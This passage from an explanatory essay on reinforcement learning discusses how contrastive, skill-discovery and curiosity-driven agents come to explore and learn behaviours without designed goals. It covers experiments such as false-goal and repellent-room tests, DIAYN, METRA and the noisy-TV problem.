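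In another simulation, Bastankhah and colleagues gave the agent an imaginary goal by setting ψ(g) to a random vector that corresponded to no place in the maze. The maze had four connected rooms, and the agent started in the bottom left.

The agent still explored without the theorem's symmetry, and the similarity between visited states and the imaginary goal still fell. The vectors of the first room moved away from the goal first, and those of the top-right room, which the agent reached only in later episodes, moved away last. Vectors from newly entered rooms were still close to the goal, so the critic could separate old rooms from new ones by moving the old rooms' vectors further away. By the time the agent had covered the whole maze, every state had a goal-similarity of about zero. The agent then had no basis for preferring one action to another, so it wandered at random.

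By contrast, the agent that Liu and colleagues gave an unreachable goal got stuck. That agent used neural networks and its goal was a position in the maze, whereas the later agent used a table and its goal was a vector that matched nothing. Either difference could explain why the results differ, so we can't safely predict that agents with neural networks will achieve complete coverage as the table-based agent did.

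The imaginary goal also helps explain why adding easier goals made the robot arm worse at the hard one. Bastankhah and colleagues compared their single-goal agent with one that received a new random goal vector in every episode. They also set the vectors for two small patches of the maze at right angles to the imaginary goal, so these patches looked unpromising from the start. The single-goal agent avoided the patches, and the states it visited steadily became less similar to the goal. The agent with changing goals entered them. Its critic then had to separate the older rooms from states that already looked unlike the goal, which kept the older rooms from becoming less similar to it. This agent often got trapped in small areas where similarity to the goal had stayed slightly higher.

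So the actor follows the critic's scores, but by going where similarity is high, it also gathers the data that will lower that similarity. When the researchers trained the algorithm on experience collected by other exploration methods, it learned to reach the goal only some of the time. It succeeded consistently when the data came from a second, independently started copy of itself. The agent apparently doesn't need to gather its own experience, as long as the experience comes from something that explores in the same way.

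### Changing what looks like the goal

Falling similarity and new exploration could occur together without one causing the other. To test this, Bastankhah and colleagues intervened on each of them in mazes, this time using the standard algorithm with neural networks.

They first made the agent travel in one fixed direction in every episode, and the states along that path became less similar to the goal during training. Visiting a place without success therefore lowers its similarity to the goal.

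The other interventions tested whether similarity controls movement:

- **A new starting point.** At several stages of training, the researchers placed the agent closer to the goal. It headed for the nearest region that looked like the goal in its representations, even when a shorter path led straight to the real one.
- **A false goal.** They gave a patch in the top-right room the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often, and on its way to the real goal it frequently made a detour into the patch.
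- **A repellent room.** They gave every state in one room the negative of the goal's vector. The agent avoided the room both during training and afterwards, and found another way to the goal.

The last two tests are the best evidence that goal-similarity drives the agent's behaviour. The researchers changed only the representations, keeping the maze and the assigned goal the same, and the agent moved differently.

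It is less clear what this shows about the agent's goal. One could object that the false-goal test is unfair because the agent might be pursuing the goal it was given but be mistaken about where it is. Runners who stop at a false finishing line painted on a racetrack were still trying to finish the race. Bastankhah and colleagues come close to this reading when they describe similarity as encoding the agent's beliefs about the goal's location.

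The starting-point test is harder to dismiss, because the researchers did not edit any representations. The goal was within easy reach, but the agent went towards something else that its training had made attractive. The agent may still have been acting on a mistaken belief, but calling it that changes little about what to expect from the agent. Someone could have predicted its destination from its representations, but not from the assigned goal alone.

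Goal-similarity also has limits as a description of what the agent "really" wants. It is not a stable outcome, because the agent's visits destroy the similarity that attracted it, and nothing in the algorithm leads the agent to protect that similarity. Once training has laid a trail to the real goal, describing the agent as pursuing similarity usually predicts the same behaviour as describing it as pursuing the goal. It is reasonable to conclude that the designer's goal influences the agent through a learned stand-in, which can lead it away from that goal, especially early in training. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, although here the mismatch appears while the agent is still learning.

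The exploration is emergent in the sense that nobody programmed it and Liu and colleagues did not expect it, but the tests show that a measurable quantity drives it. Researchers can use that quantity to predict the agent's movements and alter it to steer the agent. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest using the repellent-room method to keep agents away from dangerous places. They call these experiments preliminary, and the method requires someone to know in advance which states are dangerous.

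### The comparison with R-MAX

*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) describes a well-understood precedent for this kind of exploration. Its agent keeps a model of its environment and begins by assuming that every action in every state gives the highest possible reward. The agent follows the best plan according to this model and corrects the model as it observes what happens. Untried actions keep their inflated values, so the agent seeks them out.

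Researchers call this *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. High initial goal-similarity has the same effect as R-MAX's inflated rewards, and its decline corresponds to R-MAX's corrections. Bastankhah and colleagues compared their agent with R-MAX in a small maze and saw the same progression from one promising area to the next. After finding the goal, their agent quickly switched to exploiting it. Agents also do this under posterior sampling, another classical method, where the agent acts on a guess drawn from its current beliefs about the environment.

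The main difference is that Brafman and Tennenholtz built in the optimism deliberately and proved that R-MAX achieves near-optimal average reward in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Bastankhah and colleagues have no such guarantee for the single-goal algorithm. In the worst case, their table-based version might have to search every state before finding the goal.

They expected neural networks to avoid this, and tested the idea in a four-room maze with useless additions. In one version, a room had an extra coordinate that changed at random. Researchers call this a *noisy TV* because it can hold a novelty-seeking agent's attention indefinitely. In another version, the agent could move freely in a third dimension that was irrelevant to the goal. The comparison agent received a reward for reaching the goal plus a bonus for novelty. The table shows the share of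 the maze's cells that each agent had visited after 300,000 steps.

| Maze | Single-goal agent | Novelty-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 121 cells | 90% | 82% |
| With a noisy TV, 371 cells | 36% | 91% |
| With an irrelevant dimension, 1,331 cells | 40% | 65% |

In the ordinary maze, the single-goal agent explored slightly more than the novelty-seeking agent. It explored much less where the extra states were useless, and the novelty-seeking agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the noisy TV. The gap in performance was smaller. In the ordinary maze, the single-goal agent succeeded 98% of the time and the novelty-seeking agent 90%, and the noise reduced these rates by about 8% and 11%. The comparison covers only one novelty method with one bonus weighting, so it doesn't show that novelty-seeking agents in general do worse.

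Undesigned exploration can also arise without contrastive learning. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that it can arise in agents trained only to maximise reward, provided that the environment has recurring structure and the agent has enough memory to use what it has learned. Trying something new can then be the best way to get more reward later. The robot arm never received any reward, so it had no such incentive.

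### What remains untested in the robot tasks

The evidence for the robot arm is observational. Bastankhah and colleagues mapped goal-similarity across the workspace in the bin task at different stages of training, for several seeds. Early on, the arm moved its hand towards regions with high goal-similarity. The similarity of those regions then fell and the hand went elsewhere, as the theory predicts.

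But the researchers did not intervene. They could have given a spot on the table the goal's vector and checked whether the arm went there, as the maze agent did. Without such a test, the maps could also reflect some other cause that moves the hand onward and lowers similarity along the way.

The maps are also two-dimensional slices that follow the position of the hand, so they show little of the arm's remarkable behaviour, which is what it learned to do with the block. In principle the theory extends to objects, since a state includes the block's position as well as the hand's. An arm that has exhausted the states in which the block sits still should start to favour states in which the block has moved. This would explain the progression from reaching to pushing to lifting, but Bastankhah and colleagues did not test it.

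The theory also doesn't explain why one run flicks the block and another lifts it. Perhaps small differences in the initial vectors send the arms to different places first, and the trail left by the first success then determines the method. This would fit the mechanism well, but it is a conjecture. Researchers could test it by making two copies of an arm shortly before its first success, altering the representations in one, and checking whether the copies end up using different methods.

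The theorems apply even less directly to the humanoids that vaulted over walls, which had many goals and a critic based on distance.

### Building an exploration reward on purpose

If contrastive representations can produce exploration by accident, researchers might get more of it by design. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, gave agents an explicit intrinsic reward made from such representations, and no goal. They call the method C-TeC. After each action, it picks a state that the agent later reached and pays the agent the distance between the two vectors:

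reward = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(later state)‖

The reward is large when the critic rates the later state as an unlikely result of the action. This agent therefore seeks actions whose vectors are far from those of the states they lead to, unlike the single-goal agent, which seeks states whose vectors are close to the goal's.

Mohamed and colleagues also work out what the reward would amount to if the critic were perfect. Its average would be

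−Σ p(f | s, a) × log [p(f | s, a) ÷ p(f)], summed over future states f

where p(f | s, a) is the chance that f follows the action and p(f) is how common f is in the agent's experience overall. Suppose that experience is divided equally between four rooms. An action that always leads to the same room earns −log 4, or about −1.39. An action that leaves all four rooms equally likely earns 0, the maximum. The agent therefore favours actions that keep its future open. It gets no special bonus for places it has never seen, because the formula favours futures spread over states that are already in its experience.

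Mohamed and colleagues measured how many different positions an agent, or the object it was handling, reached in two mazes and a bin-picking task. C-TeC reached more positions than three established exploration methods did. Compared with ETD, a closely related method that rewards distance from the states in an episodic memory, C-TeC did better with a humanoid in a U-shaped maze, about the same with a four-legged robot and worse at bin-picking. In Craftax, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than the methods it was compared with. As with the robot arm, it worked poorly when a single network replaced the two-vector critic.

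That last result is further evidence that the form of the representations matters for exploration. It doesn't confirm the account of the single-goal agent, because Mohamed and colleagues chose their reward and trained the agent to maximise it. The two rewards also differ in the long run. Without a reachable goal, the table-based single-goal agent ended up with a similarity of zero everywhere and wandered at random. Mohamed and colleagues' reward does not fade to zero as the agent covers its surroundings, and in a simplified analysis they found no easily reached point at which the agent's behaviour would settle.

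In the U-shaped maze, Mohamed and colleagues' humanoid learned to escape by jumping over the wall. None of the other exploration methods they tested discovered this. Wang and colleagues' humanoid had learned a similar leap to reach a goal that people had chosen, but this one had no goal on the other side of the wall. The leap by itself is therefore not evidence that an agent has a goal there.

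## What do agents learn when they are given no goal at all?

Simulated robots given no goal have learned to run, hop, do backflips and fall face-first. Most of this work uses skill discovery, in which an input code selects one of a policy's many behaviours. Nobody specifies an outcome for these agents to reach, so they are better suited than the robot arm to a search for goals that nobody chose. The experiments are strong evidence that varied behaviour can form without an assigned goal, but much weaker evidence that the agents acquire goals along the way.

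### Rewarding an agent for being recognisable

Later researchers usually compare their methods with DIAYN, a version of skill discovery that Eysenbach and colleagues developed and named after the title of their 2018 paper. Its *discriminator*, the network that predicts the code from the agent's states, assigns a probability to every code.

In full, the quantity that DIAYN maximises has three terms:

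I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

S is the state, A the action and Z the code. H is entropy, which measures unpredictability, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given". The formula favours skills whose code can be identified from the states they visit, and unpredictable actions across the whole collection. It penalises skills whose code can be identified from their actions alone. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot grasping a cup. If the cup doesn't move, someone watching can't tell how much force the robot is using, so a difference in force should not count as a difference in skill.

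Each mutual information is a difference between two entropies:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

I(A; Z | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z)

Substituting these into the formula cancels H(A | S) and leaves

H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

DIAYN draws every code with equal probability, which maximizes H(Z). Training then aims to make the code easy to infer from the state while keeping each skill's actions as random as possible. The conflict between these two aims is useful because a skill that moves partly at random has to stay well away from the others, or a stray step will take it to a state that the discriminator associates with a different code.

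The exact probability of a code given a state is too expensive to compute, so the algorithm uses the discriminator's estimate, q(z | s). The agent's reward at each step is

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator is 90% sure of the right code, the agent earns log 0.9 − log 0.25, or about 1.28. If the discriminator is only guessing, it gives the right code 0.25 and the agent earns 0. Complete certainty earns log 4, about 1.39, and no behaviour can earn more than that. (The second term is the same in every state, but it matters. Without it, 90% certainty would earn −0.11 at every step, and an agent able to end the episode early would do best to end it at once.)

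Nothing in the formula refers to legs, speed or direction. Suppose one code happens to move the agent slightly left early in training. The discriminator starts to associate the left with that code, and the policy can then get more reward by going further left. The small accident grows into a skill because exaggerating it helps both networks meet their training objectives.

### Running, flipping and falling over

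Eysenbach and colleagues tried DIAYN on several simulated bodies. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. A four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curved path, but never in a straight line.

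The method also found several solutions to the same problem. In the mountain-car task, a weak car has to build up speed in a valley before it can climb to the top of a hill. The agent got no reward for reaching the top, but some of its skills did so anyway. Most of these began by reversing up the opposite slope, while others drove forwards first, then back, then forwards again.

To see how useful the skills were, the researchers scored each one with the benchmark's usual reward, which the agent had never received. Some hopper skills earned at least 1,000 points. Standard algorithms trained directly on that reward typically finish with 1,000 to 3,000 points. The comparison slightly overstates DIAYN's success, because some of the high-scoring skills only stood upright for the whole episode. Someone with access to the reward also had to pick the good skills out of a collection in which others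 fell over immediately. The ant did worse, because the benchmark rewards running straight ahead and none of its skills did that.

Even so, it is striking that any of the skills solved a task they were not trained on. The most likely explanation is that benchmark tasks tend to reward reaching unusual places, such as the top of a hill, and skills that reach unusual places are easier to recognise.

Eysenbach and colleagues found that the random seed made no noticeable difference, based partly on repeating the pendulum and mountain-car experiments with five seeds. The spread of task scores developed in much the same way each time, though a given code may not have always produced the same skill. This finding is compatible with the robot arm's use of different methods in different runs. The arm needed only one method that worked, whereas DIAYN trains an agent to produce many behaviours within a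 single run, which leaves less to vary between runs.

Drawing the codes equally often was important. When the researchers let the algorithm learn which codes to draw, it favoured the skills that were already distinctive. The rest got no practice, and the effective number of skills fell about tenfold.

### A world with three rooms

These experiments cover a handful of simulated bodies, but *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) derives which skills maximise the mutual information between states and codes in any world with a finite number of states. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its state occupancies, the shares of time it spends in each state. With three states, the coordinates add up to 1, so every point lies within a triangle. A policy at a corner would spend all its time in one state, and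 a policy in the centre would divide its time equally among the three.

The rules of the world limit which points an agent can reach. Imagine three rooms in a row. The agent starts in the middle room, and the side rooms lock behind it. It can go left, go right or wait. The middle floor is slippery, so each time the agent waits there is a one-in-six chance that it slides into a side room, with left and right equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three policies have these occupancies:

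| Policy | Left room | Middle room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Go right | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An agent could also toss a coin at the start of each episode to choose between going left and going right. Its occupancies would then lie halfway between those of the two policies. Mixtures like this fill a smaller triangle, with the three policies at its corners, and no policy can reach a point outside it. This shape is a *polytope*, and in a world with more states it has more dimensions and usually more corners.

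A reward assigns a number to each room. The agent's average reward is the sum of each room's number times its occupancy, and a sum of this kind always reaches its highest value at a corner. So for any reward, at least one of the best policies is at a corner. Every corner is also best for some reward. For instance, waiting is the best policy if the reward is 1 in the middle room and 0 in the others, because waiting gives an average reward of 0.4 and the alternatives give 0.1.

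Skill discovery also favours the corners, but not necessarily all of them. The mutual information between states and codes is the average distance between each skill's occupancies and the average occupancies of the whole collection. The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance of a skill = Σ ρ(s | skill) × log [ρ(s | skill) ÷ ρ(s)], summed over states s

Here ρ(s | skill) is the skill's occupancy of state s, and ρ(s) is the average occupancy across the collection. If the collection is half going left and half going right, the averages are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. Both skills are then 0.62 from this average, while waiting is 0.31 from it. Adding waiting as a third, equally likely skill would reduce the average distance to 0.48. The objective is therefore highest with two skills, and the agent never learns to wait, the one policy that would suit someone who wanted it in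 the middle room.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved in 2021 that this happens more generally. The learned skills lie at corners, so each is optimal for some reward. Unless several distances happen to be equal, there are no more distinct skills than states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. The eight-cell maze, with its four actions, can therefore have up to 65,536 corners but at most eight distinct skills, so supplying more codes would only produce duplicates.

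The proof concerns an idealised algorithm that maximises only mutual information and can give any policy any probability. DIAYN, by contrast, has a fixed set of codes and also rewards random actions. Four DIAYN skills that never share a state already reach the maximum of log 4, wherever they lie in the polytope. A calculation in the 2018 paper shows that two skills in a grid world do best, or very nearly so, when each covers its own half of the grid evenly. The proof therefore indicates what the objective favours, but real DIAYN skills need not lie exactly at corners of the polytope.

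### Why being optimal for a reward is not the same as having a goal

The result about corners shows that each skill is optimal for some reward. Although researchers normally use a reward to represent what an agent is trying to achieve, being optimal for one doesn't show that a policy has a goal, because the same is true of every policy at a corner, including those no one would associate with a purpose. For example, a policy that walked into a wall forever could be optimal for a reward given for standing by the wall.

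Many different rewards also fit the same behavior. Going left is optimal if the left room gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, but also if the right room gives −1 and the others give 0. Someone watching the agent go left could not tell whether it was seeking the left room or avoiding the right one. The difference would show only if the world changed. If someone added a fourth room, an agent seeking the left room would still go there, while an agent avoiding the right room might go to either the left room or the new one.

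The training history also gives reason to doubt that reaching the left room is the skill's goal. The skill was rewarded for being recognisable, and going left made it recognisable because the other skill went right. If the other skill had settled on the left first, the same training would have sent this one elsewhere. The trained policy may still have come to have reaching the left room as a goal, but only an experiment could establish that.

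The 2021 analysis gives a more modest account of what the skills are useful for. When an agent must later adapt to an unknown reward, the skills' average occupancy is the best starting point for the worst case. This result assumes an idealised form of adaptation that no practical algorithm carries out. On this account, the skills prepare the agent for goals that someone else will supply.

### Recognisable skills that stand still

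DIAYN's reward has a maximum, and an agent can reach it while staying in place. Once the discriminator can identify the code with certainty, moving further does not increase the reward. A robot that leans slightly in four different directions can receive as much reward as one that runs to the four corners of a field.

In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with 100 skill codes and a DIAYN-style reward. When the discriminator received everything about the robot's motion, including its joint angles, the reward rose faster than in any other version, but most of the skills were motionless poses. The skills covered 22.2% of the measured range of velocities and orientations, compared with 42.9% when the discriminator received only velocities. Giving the discriminator less information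 made the skills more varied because it could no longer tell them apart by joint angles.

Cui and colleagues addressed this by averaging the rewards from three discriminators, one each for velocity, orientation and the joints. A distinctive pose earns a high reward from only some of them, so the robot also has to move distinctively. Coverage rose to 58.7%, and the skills varied in gait and speed as well as posture. The skills also worked on a real robot. The training included hand-written penalties for collisions, jerky actions and other undesirable movements, so discriminability alone did not shape how the robot learned to walk.

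### Rewarding distance

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) had already addressed the problem by changing the measure of difference between skills. Mutual information depends only on whether an observer can tell two skills apart. METRA also uses the distance between the states they reach, measured as the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other.

The algorithm learns a representation φ(s) of each state, and the code z is a direction in the space of representations. The agent's reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

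(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

subject to the condition that one step can change the representation by a length of at most 1. Suppose that the code is (1, 0). A step that changes the representation by (0.6, 0.8) earns 0.6, and a step that changes it by (1, 0) earns the full 1. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the total distance covered in the code's direction. Rocking back and forth earns nothing overall. Because each step has a limited length, the agent can get a long way in the representation only by reaching states that really are many steps apart.

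This removes the ceiling that let DIAYN's agents stand still. In five simulated environments, METRA's skills covered much more ground than DIAYN's. METRA was the first method of its kind to discover varied ways for a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move around using only camera images as input. With separate codes instead of continuous directions, it also found backflips and static postures.

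METRA also makes it easy to give the agent a goal after training. A person chooses a target state g, and the algorithm picks the code that points from φ(s) towards φ(g). The agent can then often reach the target without further learning, using skills it learned by itself.

### Did the improvement come from measuring distance?

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) dispute the explanation for METRA's success. They point out that METRA's implementation limits step length only on average, so individual steps can be longer. Taking this into account, they show that METRA's representation learning is approximately a form of contrastive learning, similar to the robot arm's matching exercise. Here, the algorithm matches a movement in the representation to the code that produced it.

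This insight led to a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which trains the representation directly on the matching exercise and keeps METRA's reward for the policy. Its critic predicts a vector, the total future change in the representation, whereas an ordinary critic predicts a single number. The method performed about as well as METRA across six tasks and produced similar behaviours.

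The matching exercise has one term that rewards agreement between a movement and its own code, and another that penalises agreement with other codes. Both METRA and the new method train the policy on the first term alone. When Zheng and colleagues put the second term back, so that the policy maximised the usual estimate of mutual information, the simulated ant failed to discover any skills. Both groups' results therefore suggest that maximising plain mutual information is not enough. The groups disagree only over whether the necessary change is best described as using distance or as removing a term that discourages exploration.

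The form of the representation mattered here, as it did for the robot arm. Performance collapsed when Zheng and colleagues replaced the difference between two state vectors with the output of a single network that took both states as input.

### Changing the kind of difference that counts

A reward for distance has a bias of its own, which is that it favours fast movement. Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, wanted skills that differ in rhythm, so they replaced the straight line in the representation with a circle. The code is now a number L, and the agent should return to where it started on the circle after 2L steps. At each step it earns

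exp(−κ × Δ²)

where Δ is the difference between the length of its step around the circle and the ideal length, and κ sets how severely to penalise a mismatch. With L at 20, a simulated ant repeated its movement every 40 steps, or about five times in 200.

The resulting gaits ranged from slow to fast, whereas METRA's were concentrated in a narrow band of frequencies. When the researchers added the two rewards, they could control the direction of travel with one code and the rhythm with another. Although no person described the gait in any of these cases, the behaviours closely follow the objective: agents rewarded for being distinguishable may strike poses, those rewarded for distance learn to travel, and those rewarded for completing circles develop a rhythm.

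Skills can also depend on an agent's position in ways that an observer would not suspect. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, trained METRA on a simulated robot that always started in the same place, then moved the starting point. The same skill code produced a different path. A skill that had looked like "walk in this direction" was partly a set of movements tied to particular coordinates.

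The GenDa method makes two changes. It hides from the policy whatever the representation already captures, mostly the robot's position in the world, so the policy has to rely on information about the robot's body. It also relabels stored episodes, because the meaning of a code drifts during training and an episode's original code may no longer fit it. GenDa replaces that code with the direction in which the episode went according to the current representation.

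To test the skills, the researchers trained a second policy, this time with a reward, to reach targets by choosing among them. When a simulated humanoid started from random places, the policy succeeded 68% of the time with GenDa's skills and 4% with METRA's. From a fixed start, the rates were 83% and 52%. GenDa also found usable skills for a simulated dog and fish, where METRA had almost no success. However, GenDa still rewards distance, and the researchers expect it to do poorly at delicate manipulation, which involves small movements. It would probably miss behaviour like the robot arm's gentle lift.

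### Skills from the slow parts of experience

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) applies skill discovery to video games with an agent called Wayfarer. Wayfarer learns features of the screen that change slowly as it plays, such as those that distinguish one region of the game from another. Each feature defines two skills, one that earns reward for raising the feature's value and one that earns reward for lowering it. Some things that change slowly, such as a countdown timer, are outside the agent's control. Wayfarer therefore also trains a network to infer the agent's action from what happened afterwards, which steers the features towards things the agent can control.

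Some of the skills are elaborate. Within the first 6% of training on Private Eye, the agent learned a single skill that took it through the streets to a gun, an important item in the game. Reaching the gun one action at a time takes about 600 correct decisions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers took skills the agent had learned when it had seen only the first room and tested them in rooms it had never entered. One skill still made the agent head left and climb along ropes from several starting points, so it was not replaying a memorised sequence.

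Wayfarer is only partly reward-free. Its skills have an objective that leaves out the game score, but its main network learns from the score and decides when to use each skill, which affects the experience that the skills learn from. In Pitfall!, the agent never achieved a positive score, yet one skill crossed a deadly puddle and another leapt over holes, climbing back out whenever it fell in.

The skill that reached the gun was rewarded for changing the feature of the agent's experience that changed most slowly, and this led the agent to the gun. Most viewers would think the agent was searching for the gun. Lintunen and Machado did not test whether the skill would still lead the agent to the gun if it were moved.

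## Were these behaviours really undesigned?

In Private Eye, Wayfarer's skill reached a gun that a game designer had placed for players to find. This suggests an objection to much of the evidence so far. Researchers may not have specified the behaviours they report, but they chose the objective, the environment, what the agent observes and its network architecture. They also chose which behaviours to film and name. Any of these choices could have indirectly introduced a behaviour.

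Curiosity-driven agents are a good test of the objection because nobody gives them a goal or shows them a score. If people's intentions still shape what these agents do, that influence must come from something other than a goal or a score.

### What a curious agent is rewarded for

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, developed the form of curiosity that Burda and colleagues later tested on a large scale. An encoder φ turns each screen into a shorter list of numbers. A second network, f, sees the current screen and the agent's action and predicts the encoding of the next screen. The agent's reward is the squared error of that prediction:

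reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and aₜ is its action. For simplicity, suppose the encoding is a single number. When the agent first opens a door, the model predicts 0.2, but the encoding of the room behind it is 1, so the reward is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. After several visits the model predicts 0.9 and the reward drops to 0.01, so the agent can now get more reward elsewhere.

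These agents explore by design. People chose prediction error because pursuing it leads an agent to unfamiliar places. But the formula contains nothing about balls, bricks or enemies, so it is less obvious why a curious agent should become any good at games.

### Playing games without seeing the score

Burda and colleagues tested their curious agent in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. The agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with one type of encoder and in 70% with another.

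Beating random play is a weak test, and the curious agents failed it in a few games. Some of the other results are more impressive. When the researchers ran 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Breakout shows how this can happen. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Each hit earns points but also leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. Running out of lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent trained only to seek surprise therefore does well by hitting bricks and staying alive.

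Burda and colleagues suggest that the same is true of many games, because game designers lead players through a series of new challenges. If so, the objection is partly right. The algorithm's inventors built the agent to seek novelty, and the game's designers built the game so that seeking novelty leads to success. A high score is then weak evidence that the agent has learned the goal of playing well.

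In Pong, the agent's rallies against the computer kept getting longer while its score levelled off, so it was keeping the ball in play rather than winning. With curious agents on both sides, the rallies eventually became so long that the game broke. It cycled through background colours and stopped responding to the players, so Pong's designers are unlikely to have intended such long rallies.

What the game does after a death also affects whether agents avoid dying. Burda and colleagues' agents got no end-of-episode signal, so they experienced death as another change of screen. They still avoided it because it sent them back to a familiar starting point. A game that sent dead players to a level they had never seen would presumably encourage a curious agent to die.

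Later the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested one such rule directly in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with a reward for novelty and no access to the score. Some agents counted only the novelty they could find before the game ended, while others also counted what they might find in later games. The second group explored more rooms, and one run found 21 of the 24 on the first level. According to the researchers, an agent in the first group stands to lose all its future reward if it attempts a risky jump and fails. The rule for adding up rewards can therefore affect how cautious an agent looks.

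### The noise trap

Prediction error has a well-known weakness as a reward. Suppose one of the agent's actions tosses a coin, which the encoder represents as 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so every toss yields 0.25, however long the agent trains. The room behind the door now yields only 0.01, so the agent will do better to stay and toss the coin.

This is the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues had not noticed it in their games, so they put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent also received a reward for reaching the last room. The television slowed its learning drastically, although with enough training some agents learned to reach the last room consistently.

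In the random network distillation experiments, an agent with a prediction-error bonus fell into a trap that nobody had designed. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. This happened because of a rule called *sticky actions*, which makes the game sometimes repeat the player's previous action at random. Near the boundary between the rooms, the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across. Other researchers had proposed the rule to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

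Burda and colleagues reduced the problem by changing what the agent has to predict. Their agent predicts the output of a fixed, random network for the screen it is looking at, which involves no chance. Seven years later, Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still described exploration amid such noise as an open problem. They propose rewarding an agent for improvement in its predictions:

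reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

For the coin, both errors are 0.25 and the reward is zero. If one round of training cuts the error for the room behind the door from 0.64 to 0.01, the reward is log 64, or about 4.2.

Hou and colleagues compared several methods on a version of the mountain-car task. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

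| What earns the reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, with Pathak and colleagues' encoder | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Rewarding improvement gave the best coverage with noise but reduced coverage somewhat without noise. The collapse in the first row is striking because Pathak and colleagues designed their encoder to ignore anything that cannot affect the agent. The encoder probably failed here because the agent's own action triggered the noise.

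Belikov doubts that a better objective can solve the problem. He argues that every reward based on information has some trap of this kind, and proposes giving agents limited energy so that they can't stay in one. That would move the designer's influence from the objective to the environment.

### What the agent can see

A person's judgement also enters through the choice of encoder. Like one of Wayfarer's networks, Pathak and colleagues' encoder learns by predicting the agent's action, so it tends to keep information about what the agent can control. The 75% figure in the Atari games came from this encoder, and the 70% figure came from one with fixed random weights.

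That comparison weakens the objection, because nobody decided what the random encoder should treat as important, yet it did almost as well as the learned one. Encoding the screen did matter, since agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere. The learned encoder also had an advantage when the researchers moved the Mario agent to a new level with a different colour scheme. But a person's view of what matters on the screen can't explain most of the Atari results.

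Skill discovery depends more heavily on what the agent observes. Cui and colleagues' robot, for instance, learned more varied skills when its discriminator received only velocities. A less obvious example comes from METRA, the method that rewards skills for covering distance. When its simulated robots learn from camera images, they stand on a floor whose colour changes gradually from place to place. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) report in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* that METRA cannot learn diverse skills without the coloured floor, because nothing in the images then indicates direction. Although nobody told the robots where to go, the people who designed the simulation gave them visual information about their location.

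### Telling an agent which skills to prefer

Yang and colleagues also tried to steer skill discovery with foundation models, large models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Their method multiplies METRA's reward by a score, which is 1 if the new state is desirable and a smaller number α, usually 0, if it is not. For a simulated cheetah that observes its own joint angles and speeds, they asked ChatGPT or Claude to write a short program that checks whether the robot has flipped over. The program tests whether one angle exceeds 90 degrees. For a cheetah that learns from images, they used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to compare each picture with two descriptions, one of a robot flipping over and one of a robot standing normally.

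Without guidance, METRA's cheetah rolled over more than half the time in the first version and flipped in over 70% of episodes in the second. With guidance, it learned to run without flipping, and in the image-based version it covered a similar range of states. The researchers also guided a humanoid toward "twisted" postures, which would be hard to define in a formula. Ten people compared videos of the two methods' skills and judged the guided humanoid more twisted 90% of the time.

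A sentence or two was therefore enough to change a whole collection of skills, which supports the objection's claim that small choices have large effects. The rolling fits the objection less well. It has an obvious cause in the design, because METRA's objective favours distance and rolling covers distance. But nobody wanted it, and Yang and colleagues point out that it could damage a real robot.

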